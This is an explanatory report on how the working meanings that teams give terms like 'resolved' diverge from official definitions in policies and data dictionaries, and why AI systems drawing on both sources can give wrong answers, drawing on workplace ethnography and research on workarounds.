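# Working meanings that contradict official definitions in the data AI systems use

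## Official definitions, working meanings and the records between them

Organisations define their terms in policies, manuals, standards and data dictionaries (lists that explain each field in a database). The people who use those terms every day sometimes come to give them a different meaning, and the entries they make in databases then no longer fit the written definitions. AI systems now use both sources, so a language model can take a term's definition from the policy and the numbers from the database, with nothing in either to show that they don't match.

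Under a hypothetical company's policy, a support ticket (the file on one customer's problem) is "resolved" when the customer confirms that the fix worked. Many customers never write back, so the support team also marks a ticket resolved after 72 hours of silence. Last month the team handled 1,000 tickets. Customers confirmed 500 fixes, and another 300 tickets went 72 hours without a reply, so the team marked 800 resolved. The resolution rate is 80% by the team's rule but 50% by the policy.

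Now a manager asks an AI assistant how many customers confirmed that their problem was fixed. The assistant looks up "resolved" in the policy, finds that it means customer confirmation, counts the tickets with that status and answers 800. The right answer is 500. The assistant has quoted the policy correctly and counted correctly, and its answer is still wrong about 300 customers. Someone who knew the team would have counted confirmation messages instead. (Neither percentage gives the share of problems the desk really fixed, since some silent customers were satisfied and others gave up.)

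Real support software contains rules much like the invented team's. Atlassian's *Implement Automated Issue Inactivity Follow-ups and Closure in Jira Service Management Cloud* shows administrators how to close a resolved ticket automatically after three days without a reply. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, bills its clients for "automated resolutions". It counts a chatbot conversation as one after 72 hours of inactivity if the conversation ended in one of several listed ways and an AI check finds the bot's reply relevant. Both companies publish these rules, so they are official definitions that anyone can look up.

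A lack of further messages is still weak evidence that a problem was fixed. In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a customer described a ticket that the software tagged as automatically resolved because nobody had written for 72 hours. The support staff hadn't got to it until Monday. In that customer's trial of about 100 tickets, roughly 30% turned out not to be automatic resolutions. The figure comes from one customer, but the mechanism is plausible.

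### From an event to a model's output

An official definition is the meaning that a policy, standard, manual or data dictionary gives a term. A working meaning is the meaning a team consistently applies when it acts on the term or records it. Safety researchers draw a broader contrast between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. A record is an entry that people or systems make during work, such as a status, code, timestamp or note. A label is a record, or a judgment someone makes for the purpose, that developers use as the correct answer when they train or test a model. Ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they measure a model's accuracy.

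A customer who reported a broken printer to a support desk stops replying, either because the printer works again or because the customer gave up and bought another one. The support agent can't tell which, and after three days without a reply sets the ticket's status to "resolved". A year later, a data scientist who wants a model to predict which new tickets the desk will resolve exports the status column and uses it as the label. The model gives a new ticket an 85% chance of being "resolved", and people who read that number will probably assume it means the customer is likely to end up satisfied.

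Testing won't catch the problem, because the test labels contain the same substitution as the training data. If the model reproduces the status perfectly on last month's 1,000 tickets, its measured accuracy is 100%. As a prediction of customer confirmation, its accuracy is 70%, since it is right about the 500 confirmed tickets and the 200 open ones but wrong about the other 300.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth through choices about sources, categories and who does the labelling. In two of their examples, a label has a precise meaning that its name doesn't convey. The makers of a much-used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms put those of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and users of the data can no longer tell which ones those were. A catalogue of impact craters on Mars counts a crater as fresh only if images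 exist from both before and after the impact, so it probably records some recent craters as not fresh. Högberg and her co-authors add that hospitals that organise their work differently may use the same label somewhat differently, which becomes serious for a condition such as sepsis.

*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a looser, purely operational usage, in which ground truth is whatever the labellers label and carries no claim about an outside reality. This makes clear what an accuracy score measures, but it is little use to a manager who wants to know about customers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* advises finding out what a tool's ground truth was before trusting its advertised performance. It describes a health care organisation that piloted five tools with impressive published results and found that several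 did extremely poorly.

### What a working meaning is not

Many odd entries in a database don't come from working meanings. An agent who clicks "resolved" on the wrong ticket has made a mistake, and she would undo it if someone pointed it out. A term can also be ambiguous. The invented policy is not, but if it required only that staff "deal with" a ticket, waiting for confirmation and closing the ticket after no reply would both be fair readings, and the team wouldn't be contradicting the policy.

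Disagreement between annotators, the people who label examples for a model, needs a closer look. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, object that machine-learning research usually treats all of it as noise, and they break it into parts. In their model, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends on

μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i and σ_ijt

μ_j is the shared reading of the item, and δ_ij is the annotator's stable departure from it. β_j is the item's ambiguity or difficulty, ρ_i is the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness, and σ_ijt is momentary slips from tiredness or distraction. They fitted simpler versions of this model to 500 pairs of sentences, each with labels from four annotators. On ambiguous items, the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times higher. But they identified the ambiguous items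 from the annotation patterns themselves, which probably inflates that figure.

This kind of analysis mostly misses working meanings. Everyone on the support desk closes silent tickets, so there is no disagreement to analyze. The team's rule becomes part of μ, the consensus, and the one agent who followed the policy would be counted as wrong. Comparing labels with the underlying text has a different weakness. *LabelMate* (2026), a framework that uses a language model to relabel reports of software problems, found that the reports' original labels were not reliable ground truth. Its measures check how well a label fits the text of its report, which can expose a mismatch but can't distinguish a careless label from one that follows a consistent local meaning.

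Official definitions also change while their names stay the same. Until 18 May 2026, Zendesk's "automated resolution rate" counted only "verified" conversations, where additional signals confirmed a satisfactory outcome. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate now also includes "contained" conversations, which the AI agent handled without human involvement but without that confirmation. A company with 40 verified and 20 contained conversations out of 100 would see its rate rise from 40% to 60% when the definition changed. Zendesk announced the change and said it would re-map up to two years of past conversations, so a careful user can trace it, but anyone who compares the new dashboard with an old saved report will still draw the wrong conclusion. A working meaning, by contrast, differs from the official definition in force at the same time, and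 usually nobody announces the difference.

Falsification is harder to separate. An agent falsifies a record when she marks a ticket resolved, knows it isn't resolved in the sense her colleagues share, and wants a reader to believe it is. Closing a ticket after ten minutes to hit a monthly target would be falsification, since it breaks both the policy and the team's own 72-hour rule. The invented team would explain that rule to anyone who asked. Workarounds, in which people deliberately depart from a procedure to get past an obstacle, can also produce working meanings without any intent to deceive.

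### The newcomer test

Most of these cases can be sorted by asking whether competent colleagues would correct a newcomer who applied the official definition. This test is the report's own, and nobody has validated it. For example, a new support agent might leave tickets open when customers stop replying, because the policy requires confirmation. If experienced colleagues tell her to close them after three days, and nobody objects to that instruction, "resolved" has a working meaning on that desk. If they admit that she is right and they have been sloppy, the old entries were errors. If they don't care either way, the agents have habits, but the status has no settled meaning.

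The test draws on H. L. A. Hart's distinction in legal philosophy between social rules and habits. As Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, people who follow a social rule treat the pattern as a common standard, criticise those who depart from it, and accept such criticism as legitimate. People can share a habit without being aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses tooth-brushing as its example of a collective habit that doesn't depend on what anyone expects of others. So a count of how often agents close silent tickets can't show on its own whether they are following a rule or sharing a habit.

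Suppose the team's day shift waits for confirmation, the night shift closes tickets when it hears nothing back, and each would correct a newcomer trained by the other. The night shift then has a working meaning for "resolved", but the team as a whole does not. If each shift takes 500 tickets and gets 250 confirmations, the day shift marks 250 resolved and the night shift 400, and the desk reports a rate of 65%, which is correct under neither rule. It makes sense to apply the test to smaller groups and divide the data the same way. Where people have checked one another's labels, the method of Chew and colleagues can help to find such groups, because it shows which pairs approve each other's work more often than the difficulty of the items or the strictness of individuals would explain. If the newcomer gets a different correction every day and no grouping explains the differences, there is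 no working meaning, and an analyst should stop relying on the status.

A practice that everyone follows but nobody would defend is harder to classify. Suppose the agents all close silent customers' tickets, though each privately thinks those customers deserve a phone call. The test is what colleagues would do, so their disapproval doesn't decide it. As Shapiro explains Hart's account, people can accept a rule out of tradition or a wish to do as others do, even while they find it morally objectionable. If the agents still tell the newcomer to close the ticket, the working meaning exists and anyone reading the database needs to know about it. The practice was only a habit if they let her leave the ticket open.

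People are also poor judges of what their colleagues think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Philosophers and psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A support team could keep following its 72-hour rule in the same way, with each agent enforcing what he supposes the others want. Watching a new colleague's first week would be better evidence of the rule the team follows than asking agents whether that rule is right, because they would answer with the official policy.

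A "yes" on this test shows that a meaning is settled, but not that it is honest, because a team that inflates its figures together will also correct a newcomer who reports honestly. It also helps to ask whether the team would give the same explanation to the person who relies on the figure.

### How a document reaches a language model

A language model that has never been given the company's policy can only guess how the policy defines "resolved". The company can train the model further on the policy, let it retrieve the relevant passage when a question comes in, or put the whole policy in the prompt, the text the model receives with a request.

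Further training, often called fine-tuning, changes the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that it can answer without the document in front of it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that continuing a model's training on a small set of documents is ineffective, and its method first generates a larger body of text from them. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, trained models to reconstruct the documents, then to answer questions about them, and finally merged each model with its original version to recover general abilities that the training had damaged. In their clearest case, accuracy on questions about the documents was still only 50.5%, compared with 42.4% for training on questions and answers alone.

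A document's official standing may also have little effect on what a model learns this way. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which trained models on documents asserting false facts, found that consistency and direct repetition mattered more than the apparent credibility of the source. If that carries over to company data, one policy page would have little influence compared with thousands of tickets that use the word the team's way. The source of what the model learned is also hard to trace. Experiments by Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, suggest that a model trained on a fact tends to state it as its own knowledge, while an ordinary model given the fact in its prompt usually names the prompt as the source.

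Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. Software first splits the documents into passages and indexes them, then finds the passages that best match each question and gives them to the model with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems in which the model itself chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often. It also notes that cutting text at fixed lengths can break it mid-thought, which could leave a definition in one passage and its exception in another. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls retrieval the default for businesses whose models must answer from documents outside their training data, and warns that a model will accurately quote the wrong passage if the search returns one. On the support desk, even the right passage is misleading, because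 the policy page that best matches "resolved" describes a confirmation that 300 of the 800 tickets never received.

Putting whole documents in the prompt removes the risk that a search will miss something, but it costs more. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, tested two small models on 162 safety questions about three factory machines. The models answered 73.1% correctly with all the manuals in the prompt, against 65.4% when software retrieved passages by meaning. Including the full manuals took 26 times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) per question. Models can also still overlook a passage in the middle of a long prompt. The experts' reference answers came from official manuals and safety documents, so the score measured how well the models reproduced what someone had written down. Giving the support desk's assistant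 every document the company owns would not help it find the 72-hour rule unless one of those documents mentioned it.

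## Why people at work depart from written definitions

Sociologists and anthropologists who have watched people at work found several reasons why practice differs from what documents say. A better document removes only some of those reasons, so asking the team and updating the policy would fix only some cases like the support desk's unwritten 72-hour rule.

### Applying a rule takes judgment

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 but after 1,000 writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is going on as before. A second rule explaining how to apply the first could be misunderstood in the same way. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule means taking part in an established practice, which is roughly what experienced colleagues pass on when they correct a newcomer.

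In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, compares a plan to a map. A map can omit most of the terrain because the traveller can see it, but nobody can work out from the map alone how it corresponds to the ground. People can likewise use a brief plan because they can look around and see what its terms refer to this time. AI researchers in the early 1980s instead treated a plan as a model of action, with goals, preconditions and consequences arranged in a hierarchy. Suchman concludes that it is hopeless to try to fix in advance what an instruction will mean in every situation.

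In 1983 Suchman filmed people using a Xerox copier that was supposed to be user-friendly. Brand writes in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that the computational linguist Ronald Kaplan and the AI pioneer Allen Newell spent over an hour and a half failing to copy an article. They didn't fail for lack of intelligence, but one such video can't show whether the cause was the limits of all instructions or the copier's bad design.

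Christian Heath and Paul Luff, who studied doctors' notes, open the chapter *Documents and professional practice* (2009) with a similar point from H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher behind the newcomer test. Hart says the first handicap of anyone who regulates conduct in advance is not knowing what facts will turn up. On the support desk, a customer might write "thanks, I'll try that tomorrow" and then go quiet, leaving it unclear whether she has confirmed the fix. Two desks may settle this differently. The company can add a sentence to its policy for every such case it learns about, but each new sentence will have doubtful cases of its own. This explains why teams fill in definitions, but not why they contradict a clear one, as the 72-hour rule contradicts a policy that everyone on the desk understands.

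The sociologist Egon Bittner thought that a researcher who finds an organisation's term in its documents should watch how competent people use it in real situations, rather than assume that its everyday meaning is good enough or impose her own definition (Carlin and Slack, 2013, *Egon Bittner*). She would be imposing a definition if, for example, she counted a ticket as resolved whenever the status column contained that word. Bittner later did something close to what he recommended in a study of crime statistics with John Conklin. When the police records were unclear, they asked the officer in charge of them, and they also did their own fieldwork.

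### Records serve the people who make them

Bittner had already seen the risk of relying on files alone when he worked with Harold Garfinkel on a 1967 chapter about psychiatric records. Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the shared methods people use to make sense of what they are doing together. Garfinkel (2000), *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, is the chapter's German translation. The research team wanted to know how the psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) chose which applicants to treat. They planned to follow a group of applicants through intake, assessment and treatment and count how many dropped out at each stage.

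The clinic gave them its files freely, but the files were poor. The team had to use sociology graduates as coders and let them draw inferences. Of 47 items about applicants' dealings with the clinic, 18 had answers in 90% of cases, while 20 had answers in 30% or fewer. A selection of items from the 661 cases shows how uneven the files were:

| Item | Stated in the file | No information |
|---|---|---|
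| Clinician at the intake interview | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Patient's sex | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| First therapist's name | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Patient's age | 91.2% | 5.5% |
| Reason for not accepting the patient | 71.4% | 19.7% |
| Occupation | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Education | 35.3% | 60.7% |
| Motivation for therapy | 28.4% | 32.0% |

(The coders inferred the rest, with varying confidence.)

Clinic records are incomplete partly because some information takes longer to collect. A clerk can record age and sex at a glance, whereas a full work history takes a long conversation. But more than half the files lacked the patient's occupation, which takes only seconds to ask for. Garfinkel and Bittner therefore doubted that more clerks or a stricter manager would fix the problem. The staff were following the clinic's established practices, which included keeping records this way.

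Garfinkel and Bittner's main explanation is that a file can be read in two ways. A statistician reads it as an actuarial record, like a list of loan repayments. Anyone who knows the format, whatever their position, can work out the balance and spot a missing payment. Read this way, the clinic's files had many gaps. Clinicians could read the same files as evidence of what Garfinkel and Bittner call a therapeutic contract, an unwritten agreement in which the patient gives up much of his say over the treatment and the clinic owes him proper care in return. If a court or the university later asks whether he got that care, a clinician has to be able to build a case from the file.

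Clinicians have good reasons to keep records that seem bad. Short, scattered notes are useful to a clinician because she can fill the gaps with what she knows about the patient, the colleagues who wrote the entries and how the clinic ran at the time. She also doesn't know in advance what someone will ask, so it helps her if the entries can support more than one account, though this makes them useless as statistics. Candid entries can also put careers and the clinic at risk.

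The figures fit this explanation only in part. The files almost always included the names of the intake clinician and the first therapist, who might have to answer for the care, but a name is also about the easiest thing to write down. And half the files lacked the name of the staff member in charge of the intake conference. Garfinkel and Bittner say that the contractual reading may not be the most common one, and claim only that it takes priority when the clinic decides what to record.

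*Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies* (Rawls, 2008) recounts Heath and Luff's study of British doctors who refused to use an expensive computer system and kept their old written records. A typical entry had the complaint, the diagnosis and the treatment on separate lines. Quotation marks around the complaint could mean that the doctor didn't take it seriously. If an entry had no diagnosis, a trivial treatment and a referral to a social worker, the next doctor could infer that the patient was mentally unstable. The computer records were more complete, but they left no room for these signals, so the doctors found them meaningless. If a researcher copied a patient's "chest pain" into a database without the quotation marks, the doctor's doubt would be lost and the complaint would be recorded as an ordinary symptom.

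Sometimes the informative notes don't reach the official record. In *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, Ngin distinguishes nurses' administrative records from their clinical ones. Most of the administrative records enter the patient's medical record, but most of the clinical ones, which the nurses found more useful, do not.

A better form might not solve this. Garfinkel and Bittner point out that a form also works as a rule about what to report. A clinician who knows that neither "yes" nor "no" fits her patient may still tick a box because she wants to help the researcher, and so distort the case. If she writes a note in the margin instead, she'll soon need one for many questions about many patients. The same words on the form can also come to mean something different when the clinic changes its staff or procedures.

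So an analyst should expect fields to be fullest where staff may have to answer for their work. Other fields may be empty or hold entries that mean little to outsiders. Explaining the definitions more clearly won't change what staff prioritize. A separate study with its own staff and a fixed end date may do better, and Garfinkel and Bittner expected administrators to prefer such a study to a permanent new burden.

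### Skill travels outside the manual

Julian Orr, another anthropologist at PARC, trained as a copier technician and then went out on repair calls with Xerox's technicians in the 1980s. Orr and Crowfoot write in *Design by Anecdote* (1992) that Xerox's official position was that technicians only needed to be able to read and use hand tools, because the company's plentiful service documentation would direct everything else.

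That documentation consisted largely of decision trees. Brand traces them to the end of the Vietnam War, when the supply of technicians with military training ran out and Xerox planned to hire less skilled people. The company dropped that plan but kept the manuals. On difficult calls, technicians tried to work out what each test was for, asked customers what they had noticed, looked through the bin for bad copies and talked to one another over meals.

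In one story, an official error code acquired a working meaning. Xerox had redesigned a copier's circuit board so that it would no longer burn out if a part called a dicorotron shorted. After the change, a short made the copier crash and display the code E053. The manual's entry for E053 listed components to replace, but not dicorotrons. Two technicians spent four hours tracing the fault and found that if they ran the machine to failure often enough, it would occasionally display a second code, F066, whose entry led to the dicorotrons. Anyone who had only the manual would have replaced good parts, but technicians who had heard the story knew that E053 could mean "check the dicorotrons".

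Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, used Orr's fieldwork to draw a general distinction between canonical practice, the job as manuals and job descriptions present it, and noncanonical practice, what people do to get the job done. They argued that organisations rely on canonical practice when they try to understand or improve noncanonical practice. The two should differ most where problems are new and unusual, and where equipment has changed since the instructions were written.

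Better documentation can considerably reduce departures from written definitions, provided the right people write it. PARC first tried to help repair technicians with an AI expert system for diagnosing faults. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, explain that the technicians needed help when no standard solution seemed to apply, not with problems the manual already covered. PARC then built Eureka, a shared database of tips that technicians wrote and that other technicians and engineers checked. One tip's solution for jams of a certain coated paper began "Contrary to what we have been taught".

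In France, the developers gave an early version of Eureka to 40 technicians and compared them with 40 similar technicians who didn't have it. Brand reports that after two months, the Eureka group's parts costs and average service times were both about 10% lower, with no significant difference on the other measures. The trial was small and short, and was run by people who wanted the system to succeed, but later savings of 5–8% in Canada also suggest that it helped. The tips mostly contained know-what, knowledge that people can write down as answers or rules. Know-how, the skill people show in doing the work, is harder to put in a database. Technicians can learn from a tip which way the paper should curl, but a tip won't make them good at calming an angry customer.

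### Routines drift, and planners imagine easier conditions

*Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, 2003) distinguishes two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general idea, such as "we advertise, interview and then make an offer". The performative aspect is what particular people do on a particular occasion. People use the general idea to guide and explain what they do, and what they do gradually changes the idea. Staff at a university housing department that Feldman had studied earlier kept changing how they hired people and moved students in, sometimes to fix a bad result and sometimes because a good result had led them to aim higher.

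The written procedure is separate from both the general idea of a routine and its performances, and Feldman and Pentland warn against mistaking it for the routine. It can stay the same while the other two change. On the support desk, agents might first close a ticket after two weeks and an unanswered phone call, then after one week, and finally after 72 hours, without anyone deciding to abandon the policy. Regular revision would catch this drift, but careful drafting alone would not.

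Rawls objects generally to theories built on routines because calling something a routine doesn't explain how a worker knows when to use it. In her example, skilled workers at a steel rolling mill have to see within fractions of a second that the hot metal looks wrong and choose an adjustment. Feldman and Pentland explain well how a written procedure falls out of date, but Suchman and Garfinkel are more helpful for understanding the judgment behind each performance of a routine.

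Safety researchers start from the conditions of work. Erik Hollnagel contrasts work-as-imagined, the job as planners and managers suppose it happens, with work-as-done. He argues that some gap is normal, because planners can't foresee the time, staff and information that people will have on the day. Workers adjust by trading thoroughness for efficiency, and the adjustments that usually make the work succeed also cause some of the failures. The policy's author at the support company imagined customers who write back. The agents deal with the ones who don't. On this account the gap should be widest where the authors are far from the work and the staff are short of time. It will narrow if the authors come and watch, but a policy that still needs twice as many agents as the desk has will go on producing departures however well someone words it. (Steven Alter's theory of workarounds also begins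 with obstacles like this.)

### Targets and payment

People also adapt what they record to whoever is counting. Peter Blau's *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955) describes an American employment agency that judged its interviewers partly by how many clients they placed in jobs. Some clients were on a short layoff and expected to go back. An interviewer could confirm this with the employer, write up a job order, refer the client to his own old job and count a placement. If colleagues taught newcomers to do the same, the working meaning of "placement" included people the agency hadn't found a job for.

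At Xerox, technicians phoned in the outcome of each service call to a dispatch office, which recorded the calls they took and closed, the time they spent and the parts they used. Orr and Crowfoot note that this record fed into performance appraisals and may have made technicians more guarded with the office. Managers also equated good service with following the manual. Brand describes a technician who never wrote notes in his manual, in case an inspector took them for evidence of nonstandard service, and who kept a separate "cheat sheet" for difficult repairs. An inspector or a language model given only the clean manual would have inferred that he followed it. Garfinkel and Bittner expected something similar in clinics, where staff could meet demands for paperwork with informal reporting practices that protected their other duties and left management misinformed.

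When Xerox France offered to pay for Eureka tips, the technicians helping to design the system turned the money down. They worried that payment would lead people to write more tips of lower quality, and asked to have their names on the tips instead.

When people have a target to meet, most of their departures from the written definition are likely to improve the count. Suppose the support desk earns a bonus if it resolves 75% of tickets. It reaches 50% under the policy's definition, which earns nothing, and 80% under its own 72-hour rule. Rewriting the policy in plainer language would be useless because the support agents already understand it. Auditing customer replies would help more, as would basing the bonus on something the agents don't record themselves.

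### Do ethnographers romanticise practice?

Researchers who spend months with a group of workers may come to admire them, and Orr's book is plainly on the technicians' side. The stories he heard were also biased toward strange faults. The technicians never told stories about routine maintenance, and a good story raised the teller's reputation. Someone who learns about a job from such stories will hear a lot about the manual's failures and little about the days when it was right. The technicians complained that the expert system covered faults they already knew how to fix, which suggests that there were many such days.

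Later retellings may add to the problem. In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Cox (2007) traces how the story of the Xerox technicians changed between Orr's study and a later management case study. In *Ten Years of Talking About Machines*, Orr (2006) replies to readers of his book that the learning, the stories and the community all come from the work and make no sense apart from it.

Practice can be worse than the document. The technicians themselves disliked "shotgunning", which meant swapping in new parts until a fault went away, without learning the cause. Eureka's reviewers rejected some of the tips that technicians sent in. Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for how a group can come to accept dangerous departures as ordinary. The French trial partly answers the charge of romanticism, because it used the company's own measures of cost and time. It supports the value of tips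 that survived review, but not the broader claim that the people doing the job know best.

### How common is the divergence?

The fieldwork is much weaker evidence of how common these departures are. Brown and Duguid wrote that work "usually" differs fundamentally from its official description, but they relied on a study of one company. The researchers also didn't choose their sites at random. Garfinkel taught at UCLA and studied UCLA's clinic, and Suchman and Orr studied their own employer's copiers. Garfinkel and Bittner assert that the same troubles recur across clinics, but their figures come from one clinic.

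Rawls argues that a close study of one occasion can reveal the method people share, because they can only work together if each action makes sense to the others at the time. That is a fair defence of the study of doctors' notes by Heath and Luff, who wanted to know how the notes worked, but it can't show how many surgeries write notes that way. Even if researchers had picked five workplaces at random and found divergence in all five, the true share of workplaces with divergence could still be as low as 55%, since a 55% share would produce that result about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

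For an analyst, the share of workplaces with some divergence is also less useful than the share of terms affected in the database she is about to use. She could estimate the share of affected terms by drawing 30 terms at random from the data dictionary and applying the newcomer test to each.

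## Workarounds and fields used for something else

The support desk's 72-hour rule is a workaround, a deliberate departure from procedure to get past an obstacle. Without it, a ticket whose customer never writes back would stay open forever. Some workarounds leave no trace in a database, while others add entries that are wrong by the field's official definition but make sense to the person who typed them.

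### What counts as a workaround

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as a workaround. The usual starting point is a 1986 paper by Leslie Gasser. As *A chronology of definitions* explains, Gasser was interested in what people do when a task gets too little time, money or attention, or the wrong technology. Gasser defined working around as deliberately using computers in ways they were not designed for, or avoiding them and doing the work by other means.

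Steven Alter's *Theory of Workarounds* (2014) repeats one of Gasser's examples. Some engineering analysts knew their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids unless they entered the temperature coefficients as though the pipes would run cold. They got the right answers this way, but anyone who read their input data later would have thought the pipes were cold.

Alter's own definition is much broader. It covers any change people deliberately make to an existing way of working to overcome, avoid or reduce something they see as keeping them from a goal. The change doesn't have to involve a computer, and the goal can be personal. The definition excludes mistakes, because they aren't intended, but includes some cheating. In one of his examples, from two New England states in the 1980s, the share of strokes given the more severe and better-paid code rose from 28% to 72% after hospital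 payments began to depend on the diagnosis.

In *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) reviewed 84 papers and found five kinds of definition of a workaround, some broad enough to include a fire service employee who deliberately brought in computer viruses from home. They think this is too broad and propose a narrower definition, in which something blocks the designed path and people take another path to the same goal without completely removing the block. Under this definition, picking a diagnosis code for the money isn't a workaround, because the goal is different.

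The narrower definition does better at keeping fraud out, but it depends on how one describes the goal. The 72-hour rule is another way to achieve the support policy's goal if that goal is to get finished tickets closed, but not if it is to find out whether the fix worked. Anyone who only wants to read the database can leave this question open, because the stroke codes stopped being comparable over time whatever the doctors' motives were. *Workarounds in Information Systems Research* (Ejnefjäll, Ågerfalk and Hedrén, 2023) added 31 newer papers to the review and still found researchers using "workaround" for different things.

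Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's three groups of workarounds are more useful for understanding data. People who bypass a system, for example by keeping notes on paper, leave gaps in it. People who use an additional system, such as a private spreadsheet, leave the official records complete but keep some of what they know elsewhere. People who use a system differently from how its designers intended can leave entries that look normal but mean something else. Almost all of the 84 papers described at least one workaround of this third kind.

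### How one arises

Alter mentions a company whose purchasing software couldn't issue an order for zero dollars. When a supplier offered something for free, staff entered a price of five dollars. His theory breaks a case like this into steps. The details below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

Managers want a record of every order, and the software's designers assume that every order costs something. Their intentions shape the rules, software, targets and checks that a buyer works under. When she tries to order a free sample, the form rejects a price of zero, and she sees a need for a workaround. The options she knows of are to ask the IT department for a change, order by phone or make up a small price. She weighs the effort, benefit and risk of each, including whether anyone would notice and whether it seems honest, and she may drop the idea. If she enters five dollars, the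 local consequence is that the order goes out, and a broader one is that the accounts record a five-dollar charge that nobody owes.

The theory is a helpful checklist, but nobody has tested it properly. Alter collected about 300 articles and revised his diagram until it fitted the examples, so that fit is not evidence for the theory. He also admits that his search found no workarounds that people considered but never tried, which makes it hard to tell what stops them. In 2019, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found several papers that cited his definition but none that used his theory. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) used the theory to interpret an insider's account of generative AI at work. Buyers may also weigh their options much less than the theory suggests, particularly if they type "5" because it worked before.

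### How a field gets a second meaning

Suppose the buyer's company places 1,000 orders a year, of which 100 are for free items and 20 are for items that really cost five dollars. The form has no way to record "free", so the buyer and her colleagues enter 5 instead. The data dictionary still defines the field as the price agreed with the supplier, and no automatic check will flag these entries, because five dollars is a possible price.

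A year later, an analyst asks how many orders were free. The database gives 0, but the right answer is 100. If someone tells her about the workaround and she changes every five-dollar order to zero, she gets 120, which is closer but includes 20 orders that really did cost five dollars. To separate the two groups, she needs another source, such as the suppliers' invoices.

A code that can't be a real value won't be mistaken for one. *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani, 2025) describes an example from Eclipse, a set of tools for software developers. Developers modelling their data in Eclipse have to enter the maximum number of items that something can link to. The standard notation for "unlimited" is an asterisk, but the field only accepts whole numbers, so developers often enter -1 or 1000 instead. A reader who sees -1 at least knows to look it up,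 because nothing can link to minus one items, whereas 1000 could be a real limit.

Eclipse's documentation now includes this workaround as a feature, so the working meaning of -1, an infinite limit, is now official. This helps only people who read the documentation. Anyone who treats -1 as an ordinary number when averaging the limits 1, 4 and -1 will get about 1.3, even though the third limit is infinite.

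Alter's review describes cases that more closely resemble the support desk example. Users of business software at a large government agency recorded credit card payments in a field meant for a statistical code. Social workers at a children's agency, under pressure to meet targets, logged some cases as completed while holding them for further review. An outsider who counted the completed cases would have made the same mistake as the AI assistant that counted 800 resolved tickets.

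Researchers disagree about how much colleagues copy one another's workarounds. Wolf, Bartelheimer and Beverungen (2020), in *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms for Restructuring and Redesigning Organizations*, studied nine workarounds in three organisations and concluded that they can spread when co-workers see or hear about them. But van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, traced ten workarounds through 13 years of data from a university hospital and found that workers seemed to adopt them to meet their own needs, not because a group took up one person's discovery.

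Each could be true of some workarounds. If ten buyers each discover the five-dollar trick alone, the data look the same as if one had taught the other nine. But buyers who found it independently may not pass the newcomer test, because people who share a trick by coincidence have no reason to correct someone who does it another way. Van der Waal and colleagues also found that some workarounds stayed stable while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously, so an analyst who learns what an entry means this year can't assume it meant the same five years ago.

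### An experiment with forms that don't fit

Zaheri and colleagues, at the Université de Montréal, studied what people do when their data don't fit a form. They wrote three small programs, for recording exam grades, registering a new employee and signing people up for a conference. Fifteen participants each copied 26 prepared records into each program. Fifteen of the 26 records didn't fit the form, for a total of 675 misaligned records (15 people × 3 programs × 15 records). The instructions didn't mention workarounds.

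Each program's dataset contained three of the six kinds of misaligned records, with five records of each kind. Some had an obvious problem, such as a total of 105 when the maximum grade was 100. Others had a problem that was easy to miss, such as a total of only 95 for a student who had done the bonus question. The rest contained too much detail, used an unusual format, made no sense (such as -1 hours of remote work) or could mean several things.

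Participants gave up on only 22 records, about 3%. They found some way of dealing with the other 653, and for 245 records they combined more than one. The paper reports 920 workarounds, but this total includes the 22 records where people did nothing, so the number of actual workarounds is 898. The researchers sorted them into four types:

| Type | What the participant did | Example |
|---|---|---|
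| Functional adjustment | Used part of the form for something else | Ticked "allergic" to indicate a dietary preference |
| Data adjustment | Changed the data to fit | Chose "Pasta (veg)" for "Pasta with meat" |
| Fallback | Explained the problem elsewhere | Wrote in a general comment box |
| Data loss | Left something out | Entered the first of three phone numbers |

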